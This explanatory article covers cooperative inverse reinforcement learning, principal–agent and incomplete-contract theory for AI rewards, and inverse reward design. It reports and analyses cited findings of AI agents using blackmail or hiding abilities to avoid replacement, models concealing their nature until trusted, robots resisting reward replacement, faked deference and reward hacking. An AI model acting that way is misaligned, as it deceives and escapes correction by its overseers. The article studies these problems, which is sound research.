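# Models of AI assistance in which the human and the AI do not share a payoff

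## What the common-payoff assumption says and what depends on it

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) is a mathematical model of a person and an AI system working together on a task when only the person knows the goal. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues proposed it in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) as a formal version of the value alignment problem, which is how to get AI systems to act on what people value. Many researchers now call such a model an assistance game. The human and the AI system (called the "robot", whether or not it has a body) have a common payoff, which means that in every outcome both receive the same reward, and that reward is the human's.

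Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) takes its name from inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), a family of methods for inferring someone's goals from their behaviour. IRL alone is a poor way to build a helpful robot, because a robot that watched a person make coffee every morning and adopted the goal it inferred would try to get coffee for itself. IRL also assumes that the person acts as an expert would with no robot around, which leaves out teaching. For example, making one cup quickly and in silence is a bad way to show a robot where the spare coffee is. CIRL gives the robot a fixed objective, to maximise the human's reward, whatever that turns out to be. It also makes the human a player who can take into account what the robot doesn't know when planning what to do.

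### The game

A CIRL game has these parts:

- a set of world states *s*, which both players can see
- a set of actions for the human, *h*, and another for the robot, *r*
- a rule giving the probability of each next state, given the current state and the two actions
- a reward parameter θ, which encodes what the human wants and which only the human sees
- a reward function R(*s*, *h*, *r*; θ)
- a starting distribution over states and values of θ, which both players know
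- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less

The game begins with a random draw of the initial state and the reward parameter θ. At each step, both players see the state *s* and choose their actions, *h* for the human and *r* for the robot. Both receive the reward R(*s*, *h*, *r*; θ) and see each other's action, and the game moves to the next state. A policy is a complete plan for choosing actions, and the value of a pair of policies is the expected discounted sum of rewards. The robot receives the reward but cannot base its actions on the rewards so far, so its evidence about θ comes from what the human does.

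### Paperclips and staples

The 2016 paper illustrates this with a human and a robot making office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, where θ is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The human goes first and makes two staples, one of each item, or two paperclips. The robot then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each, and the game ends.

The robot's part of the problem is easy to solve. The robot moves last and will learn nothing more, so its best action is the one that suits the average θ given what it has seen. For example, if it knows that the human makes two staples whenever θ is below 1/3, and it sees the human make two staples, it should act as though θ were 1/6.

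A human who ignores the robot makes two staples when θ is below 0.5, two paperclips when it is above, and one of each only when it is exactly 0.5. A robot that expects this responds to two staples with 90 more staples, to two paperclips with 90 more paperclips, and to one of each with 50 more of each. If θ = 0.49, a paperclip is worth 0.49 and a staple 0.51. Two staples are then worth 1.02, and the robot's 90 more bring the joint total to 92 × 0.51 = 46.9. One of each is worth 0.02 less, but the robot's 50 more of each bring the joint total to 51.

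The doctoral thesis *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives the general rule. The human is in effect choosing between 92 staples, 51 of each, and 92 paperclips. If a paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, the mixed option is best when 51 exceeds both 92(1 − θ) and 92θ, which happens when θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.446 to 0.554. The human teaches because a better-informed robot gets the human a higher payoff, and the robot learns for the same reason, since the game does not reward teaching or learning in themselves.

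In this toy example, teaching raises the expected total, averaged over all values of θ, only from 69 to about 69.3. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found a much bigger effect in simulations where a human steers a robot around a grid and the robot later acts alone. They measured regret, the reward lost because the robot had to infer θ. Over 500 randomly drawn reward functions, replacing expert demonstration with teaching cut regret from 11.3 to 0.2 when three features determined the reward, and from 16.1 to 4.3 when ten did. The simulated humans were algorithms, so the result concerns the incentive to teach and doesn't show how well people teach.

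### What follows from the shared payoff

When the human and the robot share a payoff, every pair of policies has a single score. That makes "the best joint policy" well defined, and a pair that is best for the human is also best for the robot.

The common-payoff assumption also makes the planning problem smaller. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a hypothetical coordinator who sees everything that both players see, but not θ. On each turn the coordinator gives the robot an action and the human a rule, such as "take bread if you want a sandwich, tomatoes if you want soup". They prove that this coordinator can match any pair of policies. The two-player game therefore reduces to a single-actor planning problem with hidden information (a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP). The number of hidden states is only the number of world states times the number of possible values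 of θ. Team problems in which several players hold private information are in general far harder. The reduction depends on the common payoff because it makes both players content to follow the plan that is best for the team.

A corollary is that the robot doesn't need to remember the history of the interaction. At least one optimal pair of policies depends only on the current state and the robot's belief about θ, meaning the probabilities it assigns to the possible values.

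The reduction can require a large search, because the coordinator has to consider every possible rule for the human. In the cooking game from *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018), each player has four options per turn and there are two possible dishes, which makes 4² × 4 = 64 combined actions. With ten dishes there would be over four million. The paper's method calculates the human's best reply to the robot's plan, so that only the robot's four options remain to search. It also works for imperfect humans, provided their choices depend on how good each action is given what the robot will do. The method relies on the common payoff too, since it uses the values computed for the robot's plan as the human's values. The best-known argument that a robot unsure of θ will let a person switch it off also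 relies on the common payoff.

A shared payoff doesn't guarantee that the players understand each other. In an equilibrium, no player gains by changing only their own strategy, and Hadfield-Menell's thesis proves that a CIRL game can have equilibria worse than the best joint policy. In the proof's example, a human who may like or hate lava demonstrates a route on a map without any, and the robot later works on a map that may have some. Several demonstration routes are equally good. If the human picks among them at random, the robot learns nothing about lava, and neither player can improve the payoff by changing strategy alone. They would do better with a code in which one route means "lava is good" and another means "lava is bad", but a robot that swapped the two meanings would be wrong every time.

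Learning to coordinate through repeated play also has limits, even when the two players have no conflict of interest. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives efficient algorithms with which the players approach at least 1 − 1/e, about 63 percent, of the reward of the best fixed joint policy. It also proves that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction unless a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is false.

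### General-sum games and the principal–agent problem

In a general-sum game, each player has their own payoff, and these payoffs may partly agree and partly conflict. There may be no outcome that is best for everyone, so theorists usually look for equilibria, in which no player can gain by changing their strategy alone. An equilibrium can still be bad for every player. *GTAlign* (2025) models a chat in which the user asks a vague or a detailed question and the assistant can answer directly, ask for clarification, or do both. A vague question and a direct answer form an equilibrium that gives each side a payoff of 1, but each would get 3 if the user asked a detailed question and the assistant both answered it and asked a follow-up question.

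In the office-supplies game, a small difference in payoffs can leave the human much worse off, even when the human knows θ and the robot reasons perfectly. Suppose the robot's own payoff puts 0.2 more weight on paperclips than the human's does (up to a maximum of 1), and 0.2 less on staples. If a human near θ = 0.5 makes one of each, as before, the robot now weights paperclips at 0.7 and makes 90 of them. Humans just below 0.5 anticipate this and make two staples instead. The robot then infers an average θ of 0.25 from two staples, so its own weight on paperclips is 0.45. At that weight, 50 of both is worth 50 to the robot, slightly more than the 49.5 it would get from 90 staples. In one equilibrium of the altered game, the robot therefore responds to two staples by making 50 of both. A human with θ = 0.1, who strongly prefers staples, gets a payoff of 51.8, compared with 82.8 in the common-payoff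 game.

Economists have long studied this kind of trouble as the principal–agent problem, in which a principal delegates a task to an agent who may have a different objective. *Teaming Up with AI* (2026) describes the standard case: the agent puts in the effort, the principal collects the reward, and because the principal can't observe the effort directly, the agent cuts corners. This is called moral hazard. The usual remedy is a contract whose payments give the agent an incentive to do what the principal wants.

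Hadfield-Menell and colleagues discuss this literature in 2016. Human agents have desires of their own, but in AI, they write, "misalignment arises entirely from the information asymmetry between the principal and the agent", because people could program in the correct reward function if they could write it down. On that view, a machine has no interests until someone supplies them, so a common payoff is the natural starting point.

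This claim is hard to fault when there is one principal and the machine reliably takes on the objective it is given, but it depends heavily on both conditions. *Teaming Up with AI* notes that an AI system inherits goals, some of them contradictory, from different sources, and that AI agents have pursued one goal at their user's expense, in some cases through blackmail or by hiding their abilities. In his thesis, five years after the original paper, Hadfield-Menell still calls an artificial agent's preferences "much more of a blank slate" than a person's, but adds that strategic conflict returns as soon as the model contains a second human.

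### Three ways the assumption can fail

The designer can make a mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use an example from a textbook, in which a designer rewards a vacuum robot for cleaning up dirt. The robot earns the most reward by repeatedly dumping the dirt out and cleaning it up again. The designer and user both want a clean floor, and the problem is the proxy reward, the objective the robot actually has. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare such objectives to contracts that leave things out.

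The designer may also want something the user doesn't. Hadfield-Menell's thesis discusses recommendation systems that maximise engagement and so promote polarising or addictive content. Hadfield-Menell notes that even if someone found a good definition of healthy engagement, getting companies to adopt it would be a separate problem. When the designer and the user want different things, users also have a reason to hide their preferences, because the system might use that information against their interests.

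Several people may also share one system and disagree about what it should do, as a family might about the thermostat. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020) extends the model to a robot that maximises the sum of several people's payoffs. The robot's payoff is then not the same as any one person's, and someone may shift the outcome in their favour by exaggerating their preferences.

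Of these cases, better information would fix only the vacuum robot. If its designer could state exactly what a clean house means, the robot and its owner would share a payoff again. A recommender with a perfect model of its users would still serve the company's objective, and the family would still disagree about the temperature. The 2016 account of misalignment as missing information therefore covers only the vacuum robot.

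### Assistance games today

For years the practical objection to assistance games was that nobody could solve one of realistic size. Games in earlier work had fewer than 20 possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built one with more than 10^400 possible goals in the block-building video game Minecraft. Only the human sees the plan of the house to be built. Each time either player correctly places or removes a block, both receive +1, and each time either does so incorrectly, both receive −1.

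PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, mostly learned to do nothing, because its early guesses were usually wrong and lost points. AssistanceZero separates guessing from acting. A neural network predicts the house and the human's next move, and a search procedure plans using those predictions. Working with a simulated human, the assistant built 27 percent of the house and cut the human's actions from about 200 to 158. Real players rated the assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human.

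To give PPO a clearer signal, Laidlaw and colleagues tried dropping the common payoff and rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks. Its share of the building rose slightly, from 2.2 to 3.5 percent. They warn in a footnote that this no longer solves the assistance game and could be dangerous, because the assistant might learn to keep the human from building so it can place the blocks itself.

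Work in 2026 has moved towards robots that people can correct and towards language models. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, describe a block-building robot that interprets human actions as ordinary IRL does. If it starts out more than two-thirds sure of the wrong shape, nothing the human does next will stop it building that shape. A robot that expects to be taught can learn the right goal in a single step, at least in the class of games they study. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, apply the framework to language-model assistants that must choose between asking a question and acting. In household planning tests with simulated users, their assistant satisfied 56 to 59 percent of preferences, against 44 percent for a model fine-tuned to ask questions, and asked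 about a fifth as many questions as that model.

The formal model gives the user and the assistant the same reward. In practice, the assistant has no access to that reward, so it scores its options using a language model's estimate of what the user would value. It therefore maximises a proxy, and it shares the user's payoff only to the extent that the estimate is accurate.

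## Reward functions as incomplete contracts

A designer who writes a proxy reward has much the same problem as an employer who writes a contract. Both must specify in advance what they want, and the AI or employee will act on the written version. In 2018, Hadfield-Menell, a computer scientist, and Hadfield, a scholar of law and economics, worked out this comparison in detail and asked which results about contracts also apply to AI.

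In theory, an employer could write a complete contract, which fixes the agent's reward for every action in every possible state of the world. If a court or social pressure enforced it, the agent would always have reason to do what the employer wants. Real contracts are incomplete, even when they look complete. A buyer and seller who agree on the delivery of 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200, for example, don't mean the agreement to apply if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas turn out to be rotten. Reward functions are incomplete in the same way. OpenAI once trained a system to earn points in a boat-racing video game, and it learned to earn them by going in circles without finishing the race.

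Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield match the causes of the gaps one by one:

| Why contracts leave things out | Why reward functions leave things out |
|---|---|
| Nobody can think of every circumstance | Designers can't either, so the system causes side effects |
| Thinking and drafting are costly | Engineering and design are costly |
| A court can't observe or verify some facts | Nobody knows how to train a system on some goals |
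| The parties plan to renegotiate when they know more | Designers plan to revise the reward |
| The parties expect a judge to fill the gaps | Designers expect a third party to fill the gaps |
| One side keeps quiet to protect an advantage | Designers hide some data from the learner, or a powerful system hides information to protect its current reward |

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield admit that the match is loosest in the last row, because designers don't bargain with a machine over its reward. The row about courts also leaves out a difference. A court may never be able to check some facts, whereas a goal that nobody can train a system on today may be trainable in five years. Learning rewards from human feedback began as a response to that limit. But better training methods won't let a designer foresee everything, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that misspecified rewards are "routine,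 predictable, and largely unavoidable". They want AI researchers to look for the best incomplete reward, as economists look for the best incomplete contract.

### Weakly and strongly strategic AI

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield acknowledge an obvious difficulty with comparing reward functions to contracts, which is that an AI system, unlike a human agent, has no interests until someone supplies them. They answer that the designer supplies the reward as written. When that reward differs from what people value, the AI system and the people can each do well at the other's expense.

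"Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment" calls a system weakly strategic if it pursues its written reward even where that conflicts with human values. A strongly strategic system could also rewrite its reward function, alter its hardware or manipulate people. The boat going in circles is weakly strategic. It has no model of its designer, but its payoff still differs from the designer's.

Strongly strategic AI was speculative in 2018 but is less so now. Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, cite simulations in which models from every developer tested sometimes used blackmail or leaked secrets when that was the only way to avoid replacement or reach their goals.

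### Rewarding one task out of several

The economic result that transfers best concerns agents with several tasks. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) sought to explain why so many jobs pay a fixed wage even when the employer can measure output well. One of their examples is a proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Critics expected teachers to drill the basic skills tested and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing.

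Suppose an agent willingly works 10 hours and doesn't mind how it divides them between a task the principal can measure and one the principal can't. If the agent spends *m* hours on the measured task and *u* on the unmeasured one, the value produced is √(*m* × *u*), so each task is worthless without the other. On flat pay, the agent has no reason to refuse an even split, which produces √(5 × 5) = 5. If the principal adds a bonus of even a penny an hour for the measured task, the agent earns the most by spending all 10 hours on it, and the value falls to √(10 × 0) = 0.

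The damage is smaller if the agent also cares about the result. If its payoff is the value produced plus a bonus of 0.75 per hour on the measured task, the agent does best by spending 8 hours on that task and 2 on the unmeasured one, and the value falls from 5 to 4. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that the best bonus for one task shrinks as performance on competing tasks gets harder to measure, and that it can be zero. They also suggest giving the easily measured tasks to one worker, with strong incentives, and the rest to another. In the example, one worker could spend five hours on the measured task for a bonus while another spends five on the unmeasured task for flat pay, and the value would be 5 again.

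Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of a self-driving car. A designer can easily reward it for arriving quickly without speeding or crashing, but rewarding it for making room for other drivers is hard. They suggest that the designer may have to weaken the reward for arriving quickly, or sometimes leave out an easily measured goal.

The warning about distortion carries over well to AI, since it assumes only an optimiser with limited resources, but the remedies carry over less well. A person on flat pay still comes to work, whereas a reinforcement-learning system learns nothing from a reward that never changes. Flat pay makes more sense for a language model that already behaves tolerably well from imitating people, because a weak reward leaves most of that behaviour in place. Dividing up the jobs works for some tasks, but the robot that fetches the coffee must also be the one that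 avoids scalding anyone on the way.

Holmstrom and Milgrom's model also includes the common-payoff case. An agent who shares the principal's objective, like the robot in CIRL, needs no incentive pay.

*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) applies the several-tasks result to AI. In its model, a system divides a fixed amount of effort among many qualities of its output, and its evaluators check only some of them. The system responds partly to the evaluation and partly to what the principal really values. Both give weight to the checked qualities, but only the principal's values give weight to the unchecked ones, so the system shifts effort away from them whatever the training method. For example, if human raters can't easily tell a correct but unwelcome answer from a pleasing mistake, the system puts too much effort into pleasing them.

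Wang and Huang also argue that the problem grows as AI systems get more tools. Ten tools make 45 pairs that might interact badly, and twenty make 190. If testing budgets grow more slowly than that, the share of qualities that anyone checks falls towards zero. This much follows from their assumptions, but their further claim that the distortion keeps growing does not. Suppose there are many equally valuable qualities, each worth the square root of the effort put into it, and the system gives checked qualities twice the weight of unchecked ones. The value lost peaks at about 6 percent, when a third of the qualities are checked, and then shrinks as coverage falls. A system graded on almost nothing is close to being a teacher on a fixed wage. The loss would keep growing only if the rewards for the few checked qualities became larger as well. (A separate theorem about rewards that omit things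 people value reaches a much bleaker result under different assumptions.)

### Selling the firm to the agent

Another remedy for an incomplete contract is to give someone the right to decide whatever it leaves open. In the 1980s the economists Sanford Grossman, Oliver Hart and John Moore showed that joint profit is highest when an asset belongs to the person whose decisions outside the contract affect that profit most. If that person is the agent, the principal should sell them the firm. In the ten-hour example, an agent who pays the principal 4 and keeps whatever the work produces will split the hours evenly, produce 5 and end up with 1, and nobody has to measure the two tasks separately.

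Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield interpret this as a suggestion about rewards. A system that tags photographs on a social network could also be rewarded for the size of the network, advertising revenue, staff recruitment and good press. When Google's software tagged Black people as gorillas, the mistake probably hurt the company on all of these measures, so a system rewarded for them would have had an incentive to avoid it.

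In one way, selling the firm to the agent is easier when the agent is an AI system. The system needs no money to buy the firm, because the designer can base the system's reward on profit and keep the money. But someone still has to observe the returns. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that the principal can't hand the proceeds to the agent when the principal's benefit is hard to observe, and much of what people value never appears in a company's accounts. Advertising revenue is one more measured task, and it is weak evidence of whether a particular photograph has the right tag.

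Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield recognise that a full sale would mean giving the robot the true human utility function, which is the original problem. They also write as if Facebook cares about whatever its users and advertisers care about. If it doesn't, a news feed that "owns" Facebook will serve the company's interests rather than theirs.

### Signalling and renegotiation

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield are more tentative about strongly strategic systems. For these systems, they borrow from Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole's theory of authority and work on signalling and renegotiation.

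The economist Michael Spence's theory of signalling explains how employers can identify able workers without seeing ability directly. Suppose a degree raises someone's pay by 10. An able person would need 6 in extra pay to make up for the effort of getting it, and a less able person would need 14. Only able people will get the degree, so employers can use it to identify them, even if it teaches them nothing.

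A designer can't directly see how close a robot's goal is to the human's. But the further apart the two goals are, the more the robot loses, by its own measure, when a human overrides it. Its willingness to ask for human input might therefore signal alignment. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that a robot could fake this signal by asking often about choices where it has little to lose and acting alone on the rest. The designer would have to look at what the robot asks about, as well as how often.

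A harder problem is that a signal can stop being informative when the prize is too large. If the degree raised pay by 20 instead of 10, everyone would get one and it would reveal nothing. The prize for a robot that seems aligned is trust, which a system with bad goals might value very highly because of what it could do later. Rauba and colleagues describe this pattern, in which a model hides what it is like until people have given it more autonomy. Such signals seem most useful when passing the test gains the system little.

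Renegotiation matters when the parties discover that the agreed action is a mistake. The agent can then ask for payment to switch, and the old contract is the starting point for bargaining. Suppose a robot expects a reward of 10 under its current reward function, but only 6, still measured by that function, if the designer replaces it with a new one. The robot would give up anything less than 4 to prevent the change, and a designer who couldn't force the change would have to offer it at least 4. The robot would also gain by making its reward function harder to replace beforehand.

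None of this applies to a system that developers can retrain at will, so the analogy begins to hold only when an AI system can resist retraining. But contract theory also assumes that a court will hold both sides to the new deal, which is doubtful once the system can resist. The practical advice in the 2018 paper is to choose the first reward function with its replacement in mind. It might help to leave the system unsure of its reward, so that it has a reason to value correction.

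### The vase and the unstated terms

The main claim of Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's 2018 paper comes more from law than from economics. People get by with incomplete contracts because law and custom supply the missing terms. The paper illustrates the problem of a missing term with a robot that earns reward for carrying boxes across a room. The robot trained in an empty room, but now there is a vase of water in its path. Its reward function contains nothing about vases, so it knocks the vase over.

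Suppose someone hires a worker on the same terms, a fixed sum per box and no mention of vases. The worker walks around the vase. A worker who broke it might lose the job, get a bad reputation, feel guilty or have to pay for it, and both sides knew this when they made the agreement. The unstated terms also protect the worker. For example, nobody would expect the worker to finish the job if the employer had locked the door.

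Adding a rule about vases, or a general rule against disturbing things, wouldn't be enough. The boxes might contain medical equipment that injured people need urgently, in which case nobody would care about the vase. Or the vase might be sacred, and the patients might believe that breaking it would make their recovery less likely. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore want the robot to be able to work out what the people around it would condemn and count that against an action, rather than have one community's values built in. They distinguish this from learning preferences, because a norm is a pattern in how a group behaves and can't be inferred from any one person's wishes.

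Today's language models can predict what people would condemn much more easily than the systems of 2018 could, but the prediction also has to affect what the robot does. Courts and employers can't punish a robot as they punish a person, so the robot needs an internal penalty that substitutes for guilt. Someone has to write or train that penalty, and the resulting reward function has gaps of its own. The vase example shows convincingly why human contracts work, but it is less helpful for building the robot.

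Hadfield is also an author of a paper that applies the idea to language models, Stanczak, Meade and colleagues (2025), *Societal Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment*. One of its examples is an assistant that recommends an evening in a bar to someone who lives where alcohol is illegal. The authors look for missing terms in three places:

- **Social norms.** Models could learn from collections of norms and keep up as these change. A model trained mostly on text from before the pandemic might still treat remote work as unprofessional.
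- **Welfare economics.** Developers could train on a measure of welfare that gives weight to fairness between groups. Otherwise a model might go on favouring the majority because helping a minority would make it slightly worse for everyone else.
- **Law and government.** Developers could give a model written principles and train it to criticise and revise its own answers by them, as in the method known as constitutional AI.

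This position paper deliberately leaves the technical details to others. Stanczak and colleagues say that researchers have hardly studied whether collections of norms improve alignment. They also warn that taking the contract metaphor too literally encourages designers to fill the gaps by themselves. They would rather give the people affected by a model a continuing say in what it optimises for.

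### Can a machine be a party to a contract?

In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, the economist Robin Hanson defines an agent as "someone you pay to assist you" and applies the research on agents to AI. Given that definition, someone might object that contract theory has nothing to do with AI, because an AI system receives no wages, can't turn down the job for a better one, and had no desires before training.

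The lack of wages matters least, because in these models a wage affects the outcome by changing what the agent does, and training does that too. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, say that a model has an incentive towards some behaviour only when the training signal makes that behaviour more likely. The model doesn't have to think about rewards. Wang and Huang similarly argue that a system only has to behave as if it were maximising something. They suggest testing this by checking whether its choices stay consistent when its budget and the costs of different kinds of effort change.

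Researchers have added an outside option to the models in different ways. Yılmaz, Villin and colleagues (2026), in *Contracting with an Agent under Model Mismatch*, give the agent an extra action that ends the work at no cost and with no payment. Stanczak and colleagues say that an AI model "rejects" its contract when training fails to produce the desired output. This is a less natural interpretation, because an AI model that fails to learn hasn't compared the job with anything else.

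Part of contract theory doesn't seem to transfer to AI systems. Results about how much to pay an agent, or how to compensate a worker for a risky income, have little meaning for a system that needs neither. The several-tasks result still applies, because the agent in the example was willing to work from the start. Holmstrom and Milgrom note that their analysis doesn't depend on the agent's dislike of risk either. Nor does the AI need prior desires for a conflict to arise, since a written reward that differs from what people value is enough to create one.

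A more serious weakness is that standard models assume the principal knows every action available to the agent. If the designer of the boat race had known that the boat could score by going in circles, they would have chosen a different reward. Contract theory helps a principal decide how to pay an agent whose options are known, but it is much less useful when the agent has options that nobody thought of.

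Researchers can test whether language models respond to payoffs as the theory predicts. In *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Malenfant (2026) used a text game in which each of two players faces a hidden danger that only the other can look up. A player can take a reward of 0.35, or give it up and pay a fee to look up the other player's danger. In one version, a script plays the partner, the look-up guarantees that the team succeeds, and the model gets a stated share of the team's reward. With a fee of 0.10, the model gains by looking up the danger only if its share is above 0.35 + 0.10 = 0.45, although the pair gains whatever the model's share is.

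OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol switched almost exactly where the theory predicts, with an average error of 0.013 across nine fees. Claude Opus 4.8 and Nemotron-3 Ultra were also close. Anthropic's Fable 5 made no mistakes about the payoffs but still looked up the danger in 97.9 percent of the cases where doing so left it worse off, and some of its explanations gave priority to keeping the other player safe. But when models played both sides, Fable 5 stopped looking things up as the fee rose.

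Contract theory therefore describes some models well in some settings. But these payoffs were numbers in a prompt, while the 2018 argument is about the rewards used to train a model. Malenfant's main experiment doesn't vary those training rewards.

### Supervisors, solvers and auditors

Rauba and colleagues apply contract theory to systems in which one language model assigns tasks to others. The supervisor can't see everything the other models read, or how they reach their answers. If their goals differ from the supervisor's, this can lead to moral hazard, as with human workers, or adverse selection, in which a model hides what kind of model it is before getting the job.

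They illustrate a remedy with a gold mine. A good strike is worth $2,000 and a poor one $500, and hard work raises the chance of a good strike from one third to two thirds. The owner can't see how hard the miner works. A $100 bonus for a good strike makes hard work worthwhile for the miner and raises the owner's expected profit from $1,000 to about $1,433. It is less clear what the bonus or the contract would be between two language models. Rauba and colleagues concede that "contract" is ill-defined here and suggest treating a model's deployment as the moment it enters one. They propose audits, reputation systems and tournaments as research topics but don't test any of them.

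Other researchers have begun to calculate the rewards. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) describes the 2018 paper as mostly conceptual and sets up an optimisation problem with a language model as the agent. Agarwal and colleagues choose training rewards for two models at once, a solver that answers questions and an auditor that decides whether to check the answers.

In their simplest model, the solver gets an extra benefit Ω from giving a bad answer, because ordinary training can favour plausible guesses. If the auditor catches it, its reward drops from *r*_A to *r*_M. The auditor earns *r*_catch for catching a bad answer, loses *r*_fp for challenging a good one, and pays *r*_audit for every check. If a share *p* of the answers are good, a check is worth (1 − *p*)*r*_catch − *p* *r*_fp − *r*_audit to the auditor. In equilibrium this must be zero, or the auditor would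 check always or never. The solver must also be indifferent, so its expected punishment must equal Ω. This gives:

- share of good answers = (*r*_catch − *r*_audit) / (*r*_catch + *r*_fp)
- share of answers checked = Ω / (*r*_A − *r*_M)

Suppose *r*_catch is 1, *r*_fp is 0.2, *r*_audit is 0.1, Ω is 0.5, and a solver that is caught loses 2. Then 75 percent of the answers are good and the auditor checks 25 percent. If the designer doubles the solver's punishment to 4, the auditor checks only 12.5 percent, and the share of good answers stays at 75 percent. Doubling the auditor's reward for a catch instead raises the share of good answers to 86 percent.

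Training doesn't reliably settle at this equilibrium, so Agarwal and colleagues keep changing the rewards. Their controller picks one of eight reward tables, trains both models under it for a while, scores the results by the designer's values, and tends to return to tables that scored well. Those values are 1 for a correct answer that the auditor accepts, 0.5 for a caught error, 0.1 for declining to answer, −0.3 for a false alarm and −1 for a missed error. The controller automates the planned revision of rewards from the 2018 comparison.

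In tests of the method on programming problems with a small open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the share of all samples in which the solver gave wrong code fell from 61.9 to 28.6 percent. With fixed rewards, or with the solver training alone, it stayed at around 60 percent.

On LiveCodeBench, a different set of problems, the solver gave wrong code 57 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for a solver trained with a simple fixed reward. But it declined to answer so often that it solved fewer problems than the fixed-reward solver, and it scored lower on the designer's values than the original model. Values that suited the training problems gave poor results on new ones, so the designer's score table was incomplete too. Each method had only one training run, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

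### When the agent is wrong about the world

A principal and an agent can also disagree about facts, and this changes which contract is best. Suppose careful work costs an agent 1 and raises the chance of finishing a job from 0.3 to 0.8. If both sides know this, a payment of 2 on completion is just enough to get careful work, since 0.8 × 2 − 1 = 0.3 × 2, and it costs the principal 1.6 on average. Now suppose the agent wrongly believes that careful work also raises the chance of a mention in the newspapers from 0.1 to 0.3, when the chance is really 0.1 either way. A promise of 5 for a mention is also just enough, since 0.3 × 5 − 1 = 0.1 × 5, but it costs the principal only 0.5 on average. The agent expects to gain 0.5 but loses 0.5 on average.

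Yılmaz and colleagues study a multi-step version of this problem. At each step, the principal finds the payments that make the desired action look best to the agent, given the agent's beliefs, and that cost the least, given how the world really works. In small, randomly generated worlds, principals promised more to agents with wrong beliefs than to agents with correct ones, but actually paid them less and ended up better off.

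If the principal doesn't know what the agent believes, it can infer those beliefs from the agent's choices. Outcomes help little with this because they depend on the real world, not on what the agent believes about it. In simulations with 300 candidate sets of beliefs, the principal identified the correct set when each round had three steps, but sometimes failed when each had only one. When the correct set wasn't among the candidates, the principal's estimate didn't reliably settle. Even small errors in the estimate could lead to large losses.

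The method might suit an AI system working in surroundings that differ from those it trained in but that its owner knows well. It assumes that the principal knows exactly how the world works and what each action costs the agent. But people often turn to an AI assistant because it knows more about the task than they do, and in that case the user, not the AI, has the wrong picture of the world.

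## Inverse reward design: the written reward as evidence of what the designer wants

The robot that knocked over the vase had trained in an empty room. Its designer had no reason to penalize breaking vases, because the penalty would have changed nothing there. A robot that took this into account wouldn't treat the missing penalty as permission to break vases. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, turned this idea into a method in which the robot treats the written reward as evidence of the designer's true objective and interprets it in light of the world the designer wrote it for.

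People interpret each other in a similar way. Someone who hears "some of the apples are red" usually concludes that some aren't, because a speaker who meant all of them would have said so.

### From the written reward to the objective

The method starts from the reward design problem, which Satinder Singh and colleagues formulated in 2010. A designer has a true objective, a model of the world where the robot will work, a set of rewards they could write, and a prediction of how the robot will behave under each. They want the reward that leads to the best behaviour by the true objective. Singh and colleagues showed that a robot with limited abilities may do better on the true objective when its reward differs from it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume instead that the designer is limited. They also invert the problem, inferring the objective from the reward and the world the reward was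 written for.

To do this, they assume that a designer is more likely to write a proxy the better it works in the training world. Call the training world *M*, the proxy *p*, and a candidate for the true objective *w*. Let V(*p*, *w*) be the average reward, as *w* measures it, that a robot following *p* earns in *M*. The probability that a designer with objective *w* writes *p* is:

P(*p* | *w*, *M*) = exp(β V(*p*, *w*)) / Z(*w*)

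The normalising constant Z(*w*) is the sum of exp(β V(*q*, *w*)) over every reward *q* that the designer could have written, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. The rationality parameter β measures how reliably the designer picks a good reward. If β is 0, the designer is equally likely to pick any reward, and as β grows, the designer becomes almost certain to pick the best one. The robot then uses Bayes' rule to compute its posterior, the probability it gives each *w* after seeing the proxy. The posterior is proportional to P(*p* | *w*, *M*) × P(*w*), where the prior P(*w*) is the probability the robot gave *w* beforehand.

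Suppose Alice wants a robot to reach a target worth 10. Each step subtracts 1, and each step on grass subtracts an extra 1. Her training world has a six-step route over dirt, worth 10 − 6 = 4, and a four-step route over grass, worth 10 − 8 = 2. She can write a reward that penalises grass, which sends the robot over the dirt, or one that penalises every step equally, which sends it over the grass. If β is 1, she penalises grass with probability e⁴/(e⁴ + e²), or 88 percent. If β is 3, the probability is 99.8 percent.

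The robot doesn't know whether Alice minds grass. If she didn't mind it, the grass route would be worth 6 to her, and with β = 1 she would write the penalty only 12 percent of the time. If the robot starts undecided, seeing the penalty therefore makes it 88 percent sure that she minds.

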